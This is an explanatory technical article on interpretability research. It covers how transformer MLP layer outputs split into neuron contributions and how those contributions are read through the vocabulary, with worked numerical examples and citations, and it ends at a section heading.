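# Decomposing MLP layer outputs into human-readable components in transformer models

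## What an MLP layer adds and why it is hard to read

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives, after each token, a probability for every token that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the calculations inside it. In a transformer, a large share of those calculations happens in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which some papers call feed-forward layers. At every token, each MLP layer produces a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and nobody can tell what the layer has done by looking at them. Decomposing the output means writing that vector as a sum of simpler parts, describing each part in words, and checking the descriptions against what the model does.

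### The residual stream

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector they started from:

$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell)$$

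The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. A layer can cancel something already there by adding its negative, but it cannot overwrite, so the final vector equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added along the way. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer takes it in. Up to a scaling factor that varies from token to token, it can merge into the neighbouring weights.)

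After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the small GPT-2 model, the residual stream has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If we ignore the final normalisation, the score for a token such as "Paris" is a sum with a term for each layer, because the unembedding is linear. An MLP layer's term measures only its direct effect on the score. The layer's output is also part of the input to every later layer, and most of its effect may come through those layers.

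### From the formula to the neuron

In its plain form the MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The original transformer's $\sigma$ was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a similar but smoother function. The hidden layer between the two matrices is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units per layer.

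Most current models use a gated form instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the hidden layer with the entry-by-entry product of two linear maps, one of which first passes through a nonlinearity. With the Swish function in that role the result is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{in}}x\big), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

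This takes three matrices where the plain layer has two, so Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third to keep the model the same size. The model still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to faster training, using a theory for two-layer networks and experiments on larger ones. They call SwiGLU the default in modern language models. Llama and OLMo use it, and Gemma uses the same layout with GELU in place of Swish.

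A neuron is one hidden unit. In the plain layer, neuron $i$ has an input direction (row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$), an activation (the value of $\sigma$ on a given token) and an output vector (column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$). The activation changes from token to token, but the output vector is fixed after training. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its output vector, and the layer's output is exactly the sum of all the neurons' contributions plus the constant $b_{\text{out}}$. A gated neuron has two input directions, one for the gate and one for the linear input, and its activation is the product of the two branches. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses the same definition.

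A gated neuron can either add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, depending on the sign of its activation. Suppose the gate input on some token is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76. If the linear input is 3, the activation is 5.28. If the linear input is −3, the activation is −5.28, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. A mildly negative gate input still produces a small activation. At −0.5, Swish returns −0.19, so a linear input of 3 yields −0.57. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe these cases in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They also note that flipping the signs of both the linear input direction and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, so the sign of the output vector can be interpreted only together with the sign of the activation.

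### Coordinates that matter and coordinates that do not

The nonlinearity acts on each hidden number separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. If a hidden layer has two units with values (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that the nonlinearity singles out in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its directions. In a privileged basis, there is a reason for meaningful quantities to line up with single units, but no guarantee that they will.

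The layer's output has no privileged axes. Suppose we rotate the residual stream by any rotation $R$, multiplying every matrix that adds to the stream by $R$ on the left and every matrix that takes input from it by $R^\top$ on the right. Since $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R\,x = W_{\text{in}}x$, every neuron activation and logit stays the same, but the coordinates of the MLP output change. Coordinate 412 could therefore hold a different mixture of the present coordinates in a model that makes identical predictions, so interpreting it alone tells us nothing about how the model works.

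Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, carried out this rotation on a trained model, after a small change to its normalisation, and found only a tiny effect on its loss. However, in a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. They tentatively attribute these outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well and did not have the outliers in the residual stream, so the outliers appear to be a by-product of training that the model does not need.

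The choice of coordinates affects how many units are needed to account for a behavior. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that preserve Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form ("the parents are", "the parent is") when every other unit is set to its average value. The sets of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. The researchers hypothesize that this is because the hidden activations have a privileged basis.

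One could instead multiply the whole output vector by the unembedding to see which tokens score highest. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had graduate students look for common themes among the 30 highest-scoring tokens. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2, 11.8% of those tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, against 36.7% for the output vectors of single neurons. Those figures exclude themes made up of function words or punctuation. Including them raises the figure for whole outputs to 46%, so most of the tokens that fit a theme are ones like "the", "of" and commas. The output is a sum of thousands of contributions, and the more specific ones are lost in the total.

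### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in the hidden layer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity makes it hard to interpret the layer by writing down what each neuron responds to, which is the obvious approach if the hidden layer's axes are the meaningful ones.

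A popular explanation for why MLP layers are hard to read is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Here, a feature is a direction proposed as a meaningful unit, together with a rule for when it is active. In a toy experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored additional features in overlapping directions.

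An example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five features, A to E, are directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. To find out which feature is active, we take the dot product of the stored vector with each direction, subtract 0.31, and set negative results to zero.

| Feature | A active: dot product | A active: recovered | A and C active: dot product | A and C active: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
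| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is active, the recovery works but loses some of A's strength. When A and C are active together, it misses both and returns B, which is absent. A network can tolerate such errors if the features rarely occur together. The horizontal coordinate of the stored vector is nonzero for all five features, so anyone who treated that coordinate as a neuron would call it polysemantic.

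Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has one neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though no directions overlap. Superposition is much of the motivation for replacing neurons with learned features, as sparse autoencoders and transcoders do. If the hypothesis is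 wrong or only partly right, those methods might still find useful features, but the case for preferring them to neurons would be weaker.

### Choosing parts, labelling them, testing them

Interpreting an MLP layer involves three tasks that are easy to confuse: choosing the parts, labeling what each one represents, and testing whether the parts do in the model what their labels suggest.

The neurons' contributions add up exactly to the MLP layer's output. This is convenient, but it isn't evidence that any one neuron has a function we can describe, because exact splits are easy to find. A GPT-2 output is also the exact sum of its 768 coordinates, and the previous pages showed how little those coordinates mean.

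Labels are also easy to produce. When Geva's annotators saw tokens favoured by random vectors, they still assigned 16% of them to a concept. Even a label that fits may not show what the model's answer depends on. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "state". When they multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor, the model's top prediction changed for every group except "state". The descriptions in that group fit the question well (one neuron concerns statehood), but the intervention gave no sign that the answer depended on those neurons. The group may still shift probabilities further down the list, or another part of the model may compensate for the change, and we can't tell which from the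 labels.

A test can show that a component matters without showing how to describe it. For example, deleting an entire MLP layer may ruin a model's predictions, which would show that the layer matters but not how it works. Even a single part with a strong, repeatable effect can be hard to describe, and Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human name.

Bricken and colleagues want a decomposition in which we can say when each part is active, each part's downstream effects agree with that description, and the parts together explain a good share of what the layer does.

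Three measurements recur when researchers check that last demand on a replacement for the layer. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error of the rebuilt output $\hat y$, divided by the variance of the original output $y$ around its mean $\bar y$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means no better than always predicting the average output. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the intact model, $p$, with those of the model after the swap, $q$, by the sum $\sum_t p(t)\log\big(p(t)/q(t)\big)$ over the vocabulary, which is zero only if the two agree. FVU and KL divergence can disagree because FVU weighs errors equally in every direction, while later layers and the unembedding are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. L0 is the average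 number of components active on a token, so a lower value means fewer parts for a person to inspect. For gated neurons, L0 needs an activation cutoff because Swish almost never returns exactly zero, and nearly every neuron in the layer would otherwise count as active.

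## Splitting the output exactly, neuron by neuron

An MLP layer's output splits exactly into its neurons' contributions because multiplying $W_{\text{out}}$ by the activations adds up the matrix's columns, each scaled by the matching activation. If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$ and $v_i$ is its output vector, then

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

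The nonlinearity affects only the activations, so the identity holds for ReLU, GELU and gated layers. Anyone with the model's weights can compute every term on any token without training anything, and the terms add up to the layer's output apart from rounding errors.

Some models, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalise the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. The split still works because the normalisation divides the whole vector by one number and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, and we can do the same to each neuron's contribution. However, that number depends on all the neurons, so removing one neuron rescales the contributions of the rest.

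### A worked example

Take a layer with two-dimensional inputs and outputs, three ReLU neurons and no bias, and give it the input $x = (2, 1)$.

| Neuron | Input direction | Dot product with $x$ | Activation | Output vector | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 2.24 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |

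The output is (2, 0) + (−1, 2) + (0, 0) = (1, 2). Neuron 3 has the longest output vector but contributes nothing on this input. If the input were (1, 2) instead, its activation would be 1 and it would contribute (0, 3).

The first two contributions partly cancel, because neuron 1 adds 2 to the first coordinate and neuron 2 subtracts 1. The lengths of the contributions therefore sum to 4.24, while the output's length is only 2.24. Even a long contribution can be mostly canceled by other neurons. To measure a neuron's share of the output, we take the dot product of its contribution with the output and divide by the output's squared length. This gives 2/5 for neuron 1 and 3/5 for neuron 2. Without a bias, the shares always sum to 1. A neuron's share is negative if its contribution has a negative dot product with the output.

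### Neurons as keys and values

The influential paper *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets this sum as the output of a key-value memory. A key-value memory compares its input with a list of vectors called keys, turns each comparison into a weight, and returns the weighted sum of a second list of vectors called values. In an MLP layer, a neuron's input direction acts as the key, its activation as the weight and its output vector as the value. The main difference is that earlier key-value memories passed the weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and sum to 1. An MLP layer does not constrain its activations this way, so many neurons can be strongly active at once.

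The comparison predates the 2020 paper. Geva and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and others, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) traces it to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The 2020 paper added a study of the text that activates the keys.

The researchers used a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and computed their activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. For each neuron, a graduate student looked for patterns among the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, counting a pattern only if at least three prefixes shared it. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit a pattern.

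In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. For one neuron in layer 5, most of the top prefixes ended in "press", either as a verb ("It requires players to press") or as a noun ("At the post-match press"). In layers 10 to 16, topics were more common. For one neuron in layer 16, the top prefixes were about television shows but shared no particular wording. A second experiment on 1,600 neurons supported this difference, because deleting the last token of a prefix affected the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

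These results cover only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly, out of a training set of over 100 million tokens. Those prefixes may have little in common with the text on which the neuron is moderately active. Each neuron also had only one annotator, and the study did not measure how many patterns people would find in randomly chosen prefixes. The average of 3.6 patterns doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons are polysemantic, because patterns can overlap, as with the "press" neuron, whose two patterns were prefixes ending in that word and prefixes about the news.

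The weighted sum rarely reduces to a single neuron's output vector. Geva and colleagues compared the vocabulary token most favoured by the layer's whole output with the one most favoured by each neuron's output vector. In every layer, the output's top token matched no neuron's top token in at least 68% of cases. When there was a match, the token was often a common word such as "the" or "of", or the prefix had fewer than five tokens. The researchers suggest that individual neurons may store very common continuations, while most other predictions need a combination of neurons.

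### How many neurons take part

In a ReLU layer, many terms in the sum are exactly zero. On a typical prefix in the Wikipedia model, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, which still leaves roughly 400 to 2,000 terms. Some newer models square the output of ReLU, and their activations can be much sparser. According to *BitSparse* (2026), about 93% of the activations in Nemotron-H-8B are exactly zero. In a smaller model of the same kind, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Even at 93%, a layer with 10,000 neurons would have 700 active, too many for a person to go through on every token.

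In gated models, almost every term is nonzero, although many are tiny. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes a functional measure, "critical sparsity", which is the largest share of a model's activations that can be set to zero while losing at most 1% of performance.

Another option is to limit the number of terms during training. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small language models in which only $K$ neurons per MLP layer can be active on a token. A formula fitted to their losses implies that a layer with 8 active neurons must be about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to predict equally well. However, with eight active neurons, doubling the width multiplier from 32 to 64 raised the share of neurons that almost never fired from 3.5% to 22.9%. The exact sum for such a layer has only eight terms, so none have to be left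 out, but this approach does not help with a model already trained in the usual way.

### Ranking the contributions

For an ordinary model, the usual approach is to look at only the largest terms:

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation of every neuron in the layer at the token of interest.
2. Multiply each activation by the neuron's output vector.
3. Rank the neurons by the length of their contributions, $|a_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$.
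4. Keep the $k$ largest contributions, add the bias, and set the rest to zero.
5. Compare the result with the full output over many tokens, and report the difference.

In their 2022 study of concepts in the vocabulary, Geva and colleagues used this ranking to select the ten most important neurons per layer. They took the absolute value of the activation because GELU can return negative numbers. These are small, never below about −0.17, but neurons with negative activations sometimes ranked in the top ten in GPT-2.

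Ranking by activation alone can give the wrong order. In the worked example, neuron 1 has twice the activation of neuron 2, but its contribution vector is shorter. Keeping only neuron 1 gives a squared error of 5, the same as keeping neither neuron, while keeping only neuron 2 reduces it to 4.

A more basic problem is that the scale of an activation can be arbitrary. Suppose we multiply neuron 2's input direction by 10 and divide its output vector by 10. Its activation rises from 1 to 10, far above neuron 1's, but its contribution is still (−1, 2) and the layer computes the same function. The same trick works for a gated neuron if we rescale its linear input direction. Such rescaling never changes the length of the neuron's contribution.

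How much this matters depends on how much the output vectors differ in length. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the lengths fall within a narrow range in the models they examined, so the two rankings probably agree on many neurons there. They also tested a variant that takes length into account, and it scored almost the same as ranking by activation. But the procedure in their appendix applies the lengths only after choosing the neurons, so both versions keep the same neurons. The similar scores therefore don't show whether using length in the ranking would have chosen better ones.

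Even the length of a contribution says nothing about what later layers do with it. When the question concerns one particular behaviour, it makes more sense to rank neurons by their estimated effect on that behaviour. Arora and colleagues choose a number $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as the difference in score between "are" and "is", and give each neuron the score

$$a_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

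The derivative measures how much $m$ changes with a small change in the activation. If $m$ were the first coordinate of the output in the worked example, the scores would be 2 for neuron 1 and −1 for neuron 2. If $m$ were the second coordinate, they would be 0 and 2. In a full model, many nonlinear steps separate the neuron from $m$, so a derivative can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. The researchers therefore compute the derivative after replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that match the original on the given input. When they tested the chosen neurons in the original model, about 200 were enough to reproduce its preference for the right verb form almost perfectly.

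### What truncation loses

Ye and colleagues kept the ten neurons with the largest absolute activations on each token and set the others to zero. The ten neurons explained 16% of the variance of the output in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 24% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the output is therefore missing (the FVU is about 0.84 and 0.76, respectively), but ten neurons are only about 0.1% of the layer in both models. Across seven Pythia models of different sizes, the explained share ranged from 5% to 28%, with no steady trend as the layers got wider.

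The explained variance differs from a neuron's share of the summed lengths. Geva and colleagues found that the top ten neurons typically account for around 5% of the summed lengths of all contributions, and for more than 10% in some layers. Long contributions matter more than these percentages suggest, because when perpendicular vectors are added, their squared lengths add. Suppose a layer adds one contribution of length 10 and a hundred contributions of length 1, all perpendicular to each other. The long one makes up only 9% of the summed lengths but half of the output's squared length.

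A truncated sum can even be less accurate than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found an FVU above 1 when they truncated the MLP layers of Gemma 3 4B. They think the likely cause is the normalisation after the MLP layer. It can stretch a partial sum to the size of a full output, which increases the error if the partial sum points in the wrong direction. In the worked example, stretching neuron 1's contribution of (2, 0) to the length of the true output raises the squared error from 5 to 5.5. Gemma 2 has a similar normalisation, but ten neurons still explained some of the variance there, so other differences in the models or measurements probably matter too.

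A large error in the output may change the model's predictions only slightly. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map for each layer to correct the truncated sum. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders they tested, although the FVU remained substantially higher. This suggests that much of the variance lost in truncation has little effect on the next token. But the corrected sum is no longer an exact part of the original layer, and some of the improvement comes from the trained map, since the KL divergence was high without it.

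The number of neurons to keep is a matter of judgement. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend around 64 per token. They prefer a fixed number to a fixed activation cutoff because activations can grow with depth. In Qwen 3, the smallest activation in the top group is about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones, so a single cutoff would keep too many neurons in some layers or too few in others.

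### Positive and negative activations of a gated neuron

A gated neuron can add its output vector on one token and subtract it on another. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a hypothetical neuron whose gate responds when the next token should be a verb, and whose linear input direction and output vector both represent the word "review". When a verb is due and the residual stream already favours "review", the activation is positive and the neuron promotes the word further. When a verb is due but the residual stream disfavours "review", the activation is negative and the neuron suppresses the word. A single description of when this neuron is active would mix these two opposite situations.

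We can avoid this by splitting each gated neuron into two components, one for each sign:

$$a\,v = \max(a, 0)\,v + \max(-a, 0)\,(-v)$$

At most one of the two terms is nonzero on any token, so the sum remains exact and has no more active terms than before. A layer of Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons, then has 20,480 possible components.

The two components respond to different inputs. Let $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ be the gate input and $u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ the linear input, whose direction many papers call "up". The activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$. When $g$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to $gu$. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to $x$ raises the activation fastest, is then

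$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the case where $g$ and $u$ have similar magnitudes. If both are positive, the gradient points roughly along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, or "up plus gate". If only $u$ is negative, it points roughly along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, or "up minus gate". The activation is then negative, so moving along the gradient brings it towards zero, and moving in the opposite direction, "gate minus up", makes it more negative.

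The approximation is reasonable even when the two inputs differ somewhat. If $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, the exact gradient is $3.27\,w_{\text{gate}} + 1.76\,w_{\text{up}}$. If the gate and up directions are perpendicular and equally long, the gradient's cosine similarity with their sum is 0.96, where 1 would mean the same direction. Raising $u$ to 10 lowers the similarity to 0.81, because the gate term becomes much larger than the up term. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction.

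They also found that the gate and up directions are close to perpendicular in the models they examined, and that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common. This makes sense, since if the two directions were parallel, $g$ and $u$ would always have the same sign and strong negative activations could not occur. The paper also says that up plus gate and up minus gate are nearly perpendicular to each other because gate and up are, but that does not follow. The dot product of the sum and the difference is $\lVert w_{\text{up}}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{gate}}\rVert^2$, so the sum and difference are perpendicular when gate and up have the same length, whatever the angle between gate and up.

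Gerstner and Schütze found many neurons whose gate and up directions are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call "double checking". Such a neuron has a strong positive activation only when both indications of the concept are present, which fits the idea of a single combined direction.

The approximation does not cover weak activations. A slightly negative gate input with a positive linear input also gives a negative activation, so the negative component includes some inputs that do not resemble gate minus up. Most of these activations are small, so they matter less if we keep only the largest contributions on each token.

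## Reading a component through the vocabulary

Splitting an MLP layer's output by neuron leaves us with thousands of vectors, each as hard to read as the output itself. We can label them using the model's unembedding, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model computes a token's score as the dot product of that token's vector with the final residual stream. Vocabulary projection takes the same dot products with a neuron's output vector, to show which tokens' scores the neuron raises and which it lowers.

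The dot products between an output vector and the token vectors stay the same if we rotate the residual stream, because the token vectors rotate with it, whereas the output vector's coordinates change. We can calculate these dot products without running the model on any text, using one matrix multiplication per layer.

### From the logit lens to single neurons

Vocabulary projection grew out of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding after earlier blocks, as if the model ended there, and shows which tokens would score highest. In GPT-2, the very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the model the top tokens were often reasonable guesses. When a sentence about GPT-3 broke off at "an aut", the top token at an intermediate layer would have completed the word as "autoreceptor". Later layers changed this to the correct word,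 "autoregressive".

Reading intermediate vectors through the vocabulary works only if the layers use roughly the same coordinates. A model could make the same predictions while rotating the residual stream at every layer, and its intermediate vectors would then look like noise. One likely reason GPT-2 does not do this is that its layers only add to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout.

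The logit lens shows the running total. Because the unembedding $U$ is linear, we can also apply it to each part of the total:

$$U\Big(x+\sum_i a_i v_i+b_{\text{out}}\Big)=Ux+\sum_i a_i\,Uv_i+Ub_{\text{out}}$$

For a token $w$ with vector $e_w$, neuron $i$ adds $a_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to the token's score. In their 2022 study of concepts in the vocabulary, Geva and colleagues call $e_w\cdot v_i$ the static score, because it depends only on the weights, and $a_i$ the dynamic coefficient, because it changes with the text. Training fixes each neuron's ranking of the vocabulary. The activation determines how strongly that ranking affects the scores at a given position in the text, and a negative activation reverses the ranking.

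In practice, projecting a neuron takes four steps:

1. Take the neuron's output vector $v_i$ from the model's weights.
2. Compute its dot product with every token vector.
3. Sort the vocabulary by the result and read the tokens at the top and the bottom of the list.
4. To see what the neuron does on a particular text, multiply the scores by its activation there.

### What a score does to the probabilities

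We continue the previous section's example, where the input is (2, 1). Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with vectors (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "the". We ignore normalisation, so the layer's input is the residual stream itself.

| | cat | dog | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the layer | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Neuron 1 adds | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron 2 adds | −1 | +2 | +1 |
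| Whole layer adds | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Score after the layer | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Probability before | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Probability after | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Neuron 3 has the highest static score for "dog" in the layer (3), but it is inactive, so we cannot tell from a static score alone what a neuron does on a given text.

The layer raises the score of "cat" by 1, yet the probability of "cat" falls from 0.72 to 0.50. The softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score, so a contribution multiplies a token's weight by $\exp(a_i\,e_w\cdot v_i)$. The softmax then divides by the sum of all the weights, which has changed as well. The sum cancels when we compare two tokens $w$ and $u$, and what remains is a simple rule for their odds:

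$$\frac{p'(w)}{p'(u)}=\frac{p(w)}{p(u)}\cdot\exp\big(a_i\,(e_w-e_u)\cdot v_i\big)$$

Neuron 1 multiplies the odds of "cat" against "dog" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Neuron 2 multiplies them by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Together, they reduce the odds from about 2.7:1 to 1:1.

A token's probability rises only if its factor is larger than the average factor over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. A positive score therefore doesn't always increase a token's probability, although Geva and colleagues write that it does. In the example, the layer multiplies the weight of "cat" by 2.7, but the average factor is 3.9 because "dog" gains so much more, so the probability of "cat" falls. This makes a token's place in a neuron's ranking more informative than the sign of its score.

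### Direct logit attribution

Projecting a contribution from a middle layer onto the vocabulary shows how it would change the token scores if the model ended there. Direct logit attribution does the same calculation at the end of the model, dividing a token's final score among everything the layers added to the residual stream.

The final normalisation needs some care because it divides the whole vector by a number that depends on all the parts. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums*, compute that number $r$ once from the full vector and then treat it as a constant. If $z_j$ is one of the parts and $\gamma$ holds the normalisation's fixed weight for each coordinate, the final score of a token is

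$$s(w)=\sum_j e_w\cdot\Big(\frac{\gamma}{r}\odot z_j\Big)$$

The sum is exact for the RMS normalisation in the Llama and Mistral models studied. Its terms are the initial embedding and the outputs of the attention heads and whole MLP layers, but we can split each MLP term further into the contributions of its neurons.

Attribution is most useful for explaining a difference between two tokens' scores. If our example layer were the last in its model, we could ask why "dog" ends with the same score as "cat". The difference, "dog" minus "cat", starts at −1. Neuron 1 adds −2 and neuron 2 adds +3, which brings the difference to zero.

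A component's direct contribution can favour a different answer from the one the model gives. Chang and colleagues gave models a few solved examples of a classification task, then checked which answer each attention head's or MLP layer's direct contribution favoured. Across eight tasks, Llama-2-7B averaged 61.2% accuracy. The best single component for each task averaged 66.6%, and the worst averaged 24.5%, far below the 41.7% expected from guessing. The researchers chose the best components using the test questions, which inflates their scores, although some of those components also did well on other datasets. About 29% of components favoured the same answer on every test question, so their direct contributions could not have distinguished between the questions, though their effects through later layers might have.

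### What people find in the top tokens

Vocabulary projection gives a list of tokens for any vector, so its value depends on whether the lists are meaningful. Geva and colleagues tested this in the 12-layer GPT-2 and in WikiLM, their name for the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the 2020 work on key-value memories. WikiLM has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, many of them rare names, whereas many of GPT-2's tokens are fragments of words. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, for a total of 160 in WikiLM and 120 in GPT-2.

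For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 30 highest-scoring tokens and looked for patterns shared by at least four of them. The student described each pattern and classified it as semantic, such as mammals, or syntactic, such as past-tense verbs. For WikiLM, there was a third class for names, and the students also saw a short dictionary or encyclopaedia description of each word. The work took 8.5 minutes per neuron on average.

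The researchers repeated the exercise with random vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real vectors, and with the outputs of whole layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that fit a pattern. Stopwords are common function words such as "the", and here they include punctuation.

| Vectors | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron output vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Neuron output vectors, without stopword patterns | 55.1% | 36.7% |
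| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole layer outputs, without stopword patterns | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The neurons' lists were clearly more coherent than the random ones. The difference was larger for semantic patterns, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for GPT-2's neurons and 4% for its random vectors. In WikiLM, the students found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so names must account for all of the 22.7% coverage there. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Another's top tokens were "which", "whose", "whom" and similar words. The average neuron had 1.5 patterns in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2, and patterns appeared in every layer.

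Geva and colleagues believe that these figures are underestimates. The students had to judge tokens without context, and many were unfamiliar words, word fragments or words with several meanings. Some patterns, such as European villages near rivers, also take unusual knowledge to recognize.

However, generous judgements could also have raised the figures. The paper includes one complete annotation, for a neuron in layer 6 of WikiLM, in which 24 of the 30 tokens are labelled "positions/directions". These include "front" and "northbound" but also "prior" and "Then", which are about time. The student recorded a second pattern, "naming", for only three tokens, although the rule required four. Loose labels are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the random vectors went through the same process, but they make 55% a less reliable measure of how many tokens a precise description would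 cover. Even by this standard, nearly two thirds of the top tokens in GPT-2 fit no pattern.

### Promotion, elimination and extreme scores

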